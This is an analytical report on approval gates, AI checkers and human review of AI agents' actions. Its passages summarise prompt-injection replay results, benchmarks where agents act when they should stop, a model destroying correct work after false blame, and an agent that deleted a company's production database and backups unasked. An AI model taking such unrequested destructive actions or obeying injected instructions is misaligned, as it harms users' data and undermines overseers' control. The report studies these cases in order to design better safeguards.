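Waghmare and Sufi applied such a gate to 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find out what it would stop. In 949 of the runs, researchers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the call associated with it in 29 of those.

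| Rule | Attack calls held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with tracking of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility gate held all 29 calls, compared with 18 for the read/write rule, and needed only nine more approvals in normal runs. But the whole difference comes from how the gate treats web pages. The address an agent requests can carry data to whoever runs the site, even though fetching a page looks like reading. For example, an agent that has read a customer's phone number could request a page with the number in its address. The gate therefore treats a fetch as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the site is on an approved list.

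When Waghmare and Sufi counted web fetches as ordinary reading, their gate held only 18 calls, the same number as the read/write rule. A read/write rule with special treatment for web fetches might have done as well as their gate.

Both rules would also interrupt people often. Of the 770 normal runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the reversibility gate, so users would have had to respond in about 85% of those runs.

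The replay has other limits. It used one model, and the 29 attacks are only those with an identifiable call. Waghmare and Sufi also had to decide for themselves how the test tools fitted their classes. Most importantly, nobody answered the prompts, so 29 out of 29 means that a person would have had a chance to refuse each attack, not that they would have refused it.

### Whether agents know when to ask

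A model can also decide on its own to check with the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most come in matched pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes moving an image to the trash in one version and deleting it permanently in the other.

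Ten models judged every scenario five times. Scope, meaning whether the user had requested the action, mattered most. When the user hadn't requested it, the share of trials in which a model acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible lowered that share by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65, so some models barely distinguished a minor mistake from a serious one. The ranges for stakes and reversibility are rough, because 13 of the 24 scenario pairs used to measure them also differed in some other way.

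Three computer science students supplied reference answers, and the table compares each model with their majority view.

| Model | Chose the same response | Acted when the students wouldn't | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
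| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

There were only three students, and they often disagreed. Each matched the other two in 74% to 80% of scenarios, so the best model did almost as well as a student.

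A model can often agree with the students without responding to the stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement, but its rate of acting did not change in any of the 12 stakes pairs. Pochampally also wrote a simple rule that checks for risky words. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs.

Models also asked for permission less often when they had to do the task themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user in only 4.2% of the same scenarios when it had tools. The two tests differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. A company that relies on an agent to ask for permission should still test it with tools, since its answers about hypothetical actions may make it look more careful than it is.

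*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with tools on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task that the agent should complete and a version with one change that should make it stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right, so one that always acts scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%.

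Most of the failures came from acting when the models should have stopped. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have completed. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, so the passenger had already lost the flight and asking did little good.

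Newer models may do better on both tests. But an agent's own judgement is a weak safeguard for an irreversible action if the agent detects the problem only after acting.

### Written rules and enforced gates

Models follow explicit rules much better than they infer unstated ones. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, all three scored at least 97%. A company that wants approval before every permanent deletion should therefore write that down.

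Developers' published instructions vary in how strongly they encourage models to consult the user. *Magentic-UI* tells its coordinating model to do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help. This reduces interruptions but leaves the action guard to handle irreversible steps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the instructions for a second model that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The checker must judge a command by its real effect and treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. The checker's default rules block several kinds of irreversible loss, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or overwriting a project's history. After a block, the agent is told to find a safer way and not to work around the decision.

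Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, compared a written rule with an enforced gate for agents whose correct work was falsely blamed for a later problem. In one task, where the accusation concerned a website's security certificate, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that removing the certificate setting would disable secure connections but removed it anyway. Across 14 models, false accusations led agents to damage correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs.

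The researchers then tried to prevent the damage, using two of the models in four harnesses.

| Safeguard | Runs that damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.89% |
| Written rule to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.15% |
| Gate that holds destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.91% |

The approval gate cut the damage by about 72%, and the written rule reduced it by nearly as much. Unlike the rule, the gate can still stop an agent that has already accepted the blame.

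The test didn't measure human review, because the agent could open the gate itself by citing evidence. Every accusation was also false, so a gate that blocked all changes would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't show how often the gate would delay a necessary repair.

### How often agents act alone

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated how much human involvement agents have in practice. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces the study. According to a summary by Cosmic, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. About half of the calls were for software engineering.

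Another summary, *Measuring agent autonomy*, reports that the study analysed individual tool calls from thousands of customers on Anthropic's public API, as well as data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

The shares of tool calls are estimates from limited evidence, because a single call seldom shows whether the customer keeps a backup or an employee will check the result.

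If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, an agent service that makes ten million calls a day would take 80,000 irreversible actions daily. Most may be trivial, since the figure does not account for stakes. The three totals also do not show whether a human was involved in the irreversible calls, all of which could fall within the 27% that had no human involvement.

The 73% figure also includes any apparent human involvement, whether the user studies each command or presses "approve" without reading it.

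### Users who approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic initially reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Users also began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read plans more closely than individual commands.

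Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's checking model blocked 89% of the same commands.

In August 2026 the company made the checking model the default for most individual and team plans of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar mode.

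Claude Code's automatic mode sorts calls into three groups:

- Reading and searching run without a check.
- Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them later in the version history.
- Other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the checking model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

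If the checker blocks a call, the agent usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The checker should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The user must run those personally or leave automatic mode.

Automatic mode replaces most human approval with approval by a model, so it reduces human oversight even where it improves safety. Based on Anthropic's figures, this trade-off is worthwhile for routine coding. Out of 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers would have let through 910, while the checking model would have let through 116.

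Adding a human prompt after the checker would have helped very little, since the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands the checker missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have blocked about 16. The testers mostly caught commands the checker also caught. However, someone who sees one prompt a day may pay more attention than someone who sees 50 an hour, and the experiment didn't test this.

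The comparison should be treated with caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. An earlier version of the checker also did worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar before.

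Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible if the reviewer has time to examine a single important change, but it would achieve little if the reviewer had already answered dozens of approval prompts that afternoon.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, an action that almost any approval system should have stopped. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, dates the deletion to the afternoon of April 24 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he published the next day.

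An AI coding agent was doing a routine task in a company's staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them, when it found that its credentials didn't match. According to a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent tried to solve the problem without stopping to ask, by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the hosting company.

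In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, this call belonged in one of the two highest classes. PocketOS couldn't restore the data itself, and the same call deleted the backups it could reach. Railway later recovered the data from other copies, so with hindsight the action was "hard to recover" rather than "irreversible". Both classes require a person's approval, but the call ran without it.

| Possible safeguard | Why it failed |
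|---|---|
| The agent asks about the mismatch | It chose a fix by itself |
| The access key covers only the test environment | The key worked across environments |
| Railway's API asks for confirmation or delays the deletion | It ran the deletion at once |
| A backup survives | The backups were on the same volume as the live data |

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. He was right that a company can't depend on the model alone. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* also stresses that an agent's behaviour depends on its harness, tools and environment as well as its model. But the agent still deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to touch, and models in Pochampally's test usually declined this kind of step when someone described it to them.

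The task also looked less dangerous than the call was. A gate that sorted actions by environment would have classified the work as routine because it was in staging, and might have approved all of it. To detect the danger, the gate would have had to identify the volume named in the call and check its contents.

An approval prompt might not have saved the database either. If the prompt had shown only a volume's ID, a developer could easily have approved the deletion, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The narrower access key and the 48-hour deletion delay described earlier would have protected the database better.

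### Autonomy earned by record

More than 100 people from companies, governments and universities contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Developers would use data on the agent's performance to decide when it can do more alone, instead of fixing its autonomy in advance. Oversight would also depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is.

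The proposal is attractive because unnecessary prompts teach people to stop reading them, and a good record is a better reason to remove prompts than impatience. People already relax their supervision informally. The Greek Courier reports that among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

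The main objection is that a good record on routine actions is weak evidence about rare ones, just as 250 checked prescriptions in Utah may be weak evidence about rare errors. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 actions without a known mistake. If 0.8% of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's estimate, the record includes only eight irreversible actions. An agent that gets 31% of its irreversible actions wrong would have about a 5% chance of getting all eight right. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300 irreversible actions without a mistake, or roughly 37,500 actions in all.

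Liu and colleagues found that a model that completed a task correctly was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop in the version of the task where it should have stopped. The correlation averaged −0.10 across the 17 models. An agent's skill at completing ordinary tasks is therefore poor evidence that it will stop when it should.

The approval record may also be unreliable. If users approve 97% of prompts and miss most dangerous commands, a long list of approvals mainly reflects their habit of approving. A company should count an action as a success only after somebody has checked the outcome.

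The proposal can work despite the objection if agents earn autonomy separately for each class of action. An agent with 5,000 correct file edits could then edit files without approval but would still need approval to delete a database. For irreversible actions that are too rare to produce a track record, the company can test the agent in a copy of its systems, where mistakes do no harm, and keep requiring approval until the results are good enough.

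Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) go further in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arguing that systems should authorise each action when the agent attempts it rather than grant broad trust in advance. But they also identify limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as an unsolved problem, one that the military's casualty cut-off shared. For example, an agent allowed to send a customer's record to a supplier could send 10,000 records one at a time.

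## Whether human reviewers catch serious errors

Most frameworks assume that adding a person to the decision, or a more senior one, reduces harm, and their stricter tiers require it. Whether it does depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches (c in the cost formula), which few of the rules require anyone to measure. Canada's directive, for example, requires a human decision at Level III whether the official catches 90% of errors or 10%. Companies that deploy AI agents also rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

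Researchers usually test the assumption by showing people AI output with known errors and counting how many errors they correct.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best-known experiment is a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

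The figures show that expertise gives only partial protection. They don't predict how many cancers a hospital would miss, because the AI in this study was simulated and erred in 30% of the later cases, and a wrong rating isn't always a missed cancer.

Training also gives only partial protection. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious planted errors. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 14 points less, according to a newsletter by Patel. Because both groups had the chatbot, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and it doesn't show how the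 physicians would have done alone.

A study by Biro and colleagues (2025) more closely resembles the work of an approval queue. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, epocrates reports, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. The physicians missed omissions about as often as false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

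Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether showing reviewers an AI's sources helps. They gave 46 physicians a tool that answers dermatology questions and cites its evidence. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the tool's answer and citations and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

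Physicians resisted bad advice less often when a citation seemed to support it. When the physician had been right and the tool was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing citations at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been easier to convince. The result still matters for the FDA's exemption, which depends on software showing clinicians the basis for its advice, because a clinician can read a real source as the rule expects, misjudge what it supports, and approve an error.

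Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI support. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that misled an expert was higher. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong feedback lowered X-ray reading accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

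Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed.

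### Whether the person adds anything to the AI

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling an AI that was right. A full test therefore compares how well the AI performs with a reviewer and without one.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks that required making a decision rather than creating something, such as a text. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. As AI improves, there will therefore be fewer tasks where a reviewer can add much accuracy.

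Later medical trials mostly had similar results. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two follow-ups. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients, but the physicians took longer with it and didn't clearly outperform the model alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) gave physicians the AI's view either before or after they formed their own. In both cases, the physicians did better than with conventional resources, but again no better than the AI alone.

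These trials are weaker evidence against oversight than they first appear. A written case gives the AI every relevant fact, which a real appointment rarely does. Average scores also don't show how severe the errors are. A reviewer who makes five good answers about a rash worse and stops one fatal prescription lowers the average but prevents the worst harm. Oversight of high-stakes decisions is mostly meant to stop errors like the fatal prescription, and few trials measure how often reviewers do so.

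### Officials and programmers

Controlled evidence from public administration is scarce. The closest large experiment, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that design. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which more time per case wouldn't have changed.

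Government officials with the formal power to stop automated errors have faced similar pressures not to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials were supposed to check automated debt notices for welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

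Auditors found that police in Spain followed 95% of the recommendations from VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. As with the approval rates for coding tools, we can't tell from that figure alone whether police agreed after careful review or out of habit.

The most direct test of programmers is the one in which 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. Evidence on ordinary code review is indirect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines as signs of AI-written code increased. Comments also declined on changes with no sign of AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the code may need fewer comments. An experiment with planted bugs could distinguish these explanations, but none seems to have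 compared reviewers of AI-written and human-written code yet.

### Whether people check harder when more depends on it

Tiered oversight would work better if reviewers became more careful as the stakes rose. Few experiments vary the stakes, and those that do mostly use small sums of money.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows one of the experiments, which had 843 participants.

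| | Answered correctly, no money at stake | Answered correctly, money at stake | Declined to answer, no money at stake | Declined to answer, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI less often and answered a little better. But they still did much worse than people who had neither the AI nor money at stake.

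Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on reasoning puzzles. People without AI got about 46% right, while those given correct AI advice got 71% and those given wrong advice got about 31%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. When the researchers paid for accuracy and gave immediate feedback on each answer, people became far more likely to override bad advice (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback because the researchers introduced them together.

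In a third study, higher stakes seem to have made people rely more on wrong advice. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group heard that the disease was mild and stood to earn a £1.50 bonus. The other heard that it was life-threatening and stood to lose £4.50 unless they were very accurate. The high-stakes group took longer over each case but accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure and under pressure may defer to the AI, possibly to share the responsibility. The sample is small and the effect modest, so the evidence that high stakes make checking worse is weaker than the evidence that extra time doesn't guarantee better checking.

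Accountability may work better than financial incentives. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from automation bias. Researchers can't ethically test the highest stakes, since they can't let a patient die to see whether doctors check more carefully. It is safest for designers to assume that errors in a higher tier cause greater losses and that reviewers are not much more likely to catch them.

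### Why rare errors get through

The most serious errors are usually rare, which makes them harder to catch. Psychologists have studied this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

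Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The comparisons clearly support the explanation that people demand more evidence before they report a target. They show no reliable sign that people become worse at telling a target from a harmless object. Someone who has seen 99 harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless, so a doubtful shape no longer seems worth reporting. People may also stop looking sooner.

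The problem is hard to fix because that expectation is accurate. Leaning towards "harmless" is a mistake when a miss does a thousand times more harm than a false alarm, though it would be sensible if the two were equally harmful.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because journals favour striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there, but most reviewers get no such feedback. Someone who approves an agent's commands reads text rather than searching a picture, although the expectation that the next item will be harmless probably forms in the same way.

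The experiments on automation bias may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors. The physicians in Biro's study faced errors in 22% of the drafts, and the radiologists in Dratsch's study faced them in 30% of the later images, but a deployed system may make only one serious error in a thousand.

Suppose a company's agents request 10,000 approvals, 10 of which would do serious harm, and a reviewer spends one minute on each request. The review takes 167 hours. With a catch rate of 30%, close to the middle of Biro's range, the reviewer stops three of the harmful actions and lets seven through. That is about 56 hours of review for each harmful action stopped. The reviewer meets a harmful request about once every 17 hours, or two working days, so 30% is probably optimistic.

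### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and found that they give people tasks, such as spotting a faulty recommendation, that research suggests people can't do reliably. Green argues that the policies can still make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because an official appears to be in control. Agencies then adopt systems they would otherwise have to reject, and blame shifts from those who chose the system to the staff who use it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would give the public a say before the system went into use.

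IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe, and its providers relied on oncologists to notice the unsafe ones. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* advises that if a system often needs a person to step in to prevent harm, it should stay out of production until its developers have dealt with the risks. Reviewers may miss many errors. For example, if a system makes 1,000 harmful errors a year and reviewers catch 30%, 700 people suffer the consequences. But this test depends on how often people need to intervene, so a system that fails once in 10,000 decisions could pass it, even though reviewers are probably worst at catching such rare failures. An agency needs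 a separate test for those, based on how bad the worst error would be.

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Investigators also criticised Uber because its system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but watching a car drive itself correctly for hours makes such inattention likely.

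Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. The human's job could be to correct errors, shut a system down in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, slow a process down, or be answerable when something goes wrong. Each job needs a different person with different powers. An official who hears a benefit claimant's side needs time and patience, and may do that job well even while rarely finding a mistake. An emergency operator needs a working stop button and enough warning. If the law requires only "a human", an agency can appoint someone equipped for none of these jobs.

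People may be owed a human decision, like the chance to respond in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, even if it rarely corrects a mistake. Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors therefore can't settle whether to require human review. But a government shouldn't defend that requirement as a safety measure if its real purpose is dignity or accountability.

The main reply to Green is that most of the evidence concerns badly designed review. Chanda's physicians became more accurate overall, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments, feedback and rewards made people much more willing to reject bad advice. EDPS cites Sterz and colleagues (2024), who set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to intervene, have the relevant information, be free to use the power to override, and want to reduce the risk. Overseers in Poland's job centres lacked the freedom to override, and those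 in Robodebt lacked the motive to reduce the risk, but an agency can fix both problems. This reply rebuts the claim that oversight can't work, but an agency still has to meet Green's demand for evidence that its own design works.

### Measures that might improve review

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer can't simply adopt it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. However, the physicians in Chanda's study answered first and still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Deciding first also removes much of the time saved by using AI, and it suits some tasks poorly. A radiologist can read a scan unaided, but someone approving an agent's database command has no command of their own to compare with it. The system could instead require that reviewer to write down what the command will change before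 approving it, though this still needs testing.

**Limits on workload.** EDPS recommends a maximum number of cases per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. These limits are sensible because an officer with 20 seconds for each of Lavender's targets could check almost nothing. But there is little direct evidence that capping the number of cases helps reviewers catch more errors. In the tumour-cell study, time pressure made errors larger but not more frequent. In visual search, forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones.

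Sending people fewer, better-chosen cases looks more promising. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach a reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

A second reviewer helps most if the two judge separately and either can block the action. If each catches 30% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, about half still get past both. Visual search experiments have had mixed results on whether pairs miss fewer rare targets, perhaps because two people who share an expectation make the same mistakes.

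Majority voting can increase the share of errors that reviewers miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling more judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not where individuals already missed more than half of the targets. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors, the majority misses about 65%. If any one of them can block the action, only about 22% of errors get through, but false alarms increase. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches lets either person block action, which is the better design for a grave decision.

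The table compares three arrangements for the company with 10,000 approvals. In the third, software forwards 500 requests, including nine of the 10 harmful ones. The reviewer spends five minutes on each request and catches 60% of the harmful ones.

| Arrangement | Reviewers' time | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks everything | 167 hours | 7 |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can block | up to 333 hours | about 5 |
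| One reviewer checks the 500 riskiest requests | 42 hours | about 5 |

The 60% is a guess, and the third arrangement depends on the software finding the dangerous requests. But it costs a quarter as much as the first, and harmful requests make up 1.8% of what the reviewer sees instead of 0.1%, so the reviewer is less surprised by them.

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting harmless copies of dangerous cases in the queue and counting how many they stop. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the image was planted.

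Planted errors can also improve attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar ones and added displays with a known target. In one experiment, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for a letter they planted often, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for a letter they planted rarely, an increase that could be due to chance. The benefit comes mostly from people looking for things that resemble the planted targets, so planting only mass deletions may not help a company's reviewers notice a leaked password. An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that planted cases were no better than having two people screen each image.

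Planted errors give only a rough estimate of c when the sample is small. If reviewers stop 6 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 15% to 52%, and even 30 out of 100 leaves a range of about 22% to 40%. Planting errors can also change the catch rate itself. If the company adds 100 harmful-looking requests to its 10,000, such requests become 11 times as common and reviewers will probably catch more of them, so the measured rate holds only while the planting continues.

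Even so, this is much better evidence than most regulators ask for. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast such tests with checklists in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor using a checklist might tick that the overseer knows about automation bias, but this is weak evidence that the overseer will catch errors. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who worked without AI got 4% of certain items wrong, while people who worked with an AI that erred on those items got 35% wrong. A warning that the AI could err reduced this only to 32%, although warned people did better in a later phase.

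Langer and colleagues acknowledge that proper tests are expensive, need specialist skills and may produce results that don't apply in other settings. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing only where the checklist gives unclear results. This approach is too lenient for decisions that could do grave and permanent harm, because a reviewer can satisfy every item and still miss seven errors in ten. An organisation should test the reviewers before it relies on them, and again when it changes the model.

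## Whether risk tiers sort decisions correctly

Even a good reviewer can't stop a dangerous decision they never see because an organisation has put it in too low a risk tier.

### Ranking errors

Many tiers come from a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings of a harm's likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such tables can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

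Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits both scales at 0.5. A decision that scores 0.45 on each scale gets a low rating. One with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.05 gets a medium rating, because its probability is above 0.5. But the low-rated decision has about seven times the expected loss (probability times severity), 0.2025 compared with 0.0275.

The errors are worst when the most severe harms are also the least likely. If probability and severity always add up to 0.9, every decision this matrix rates medium has a smaller expected loss than every decision it rates low, so rating decisions at random would work better. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern to be common because organisations work hard to make serious harms rare. The pattern probably holds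 for AI agents too, since they misname files more often than they delete databases.

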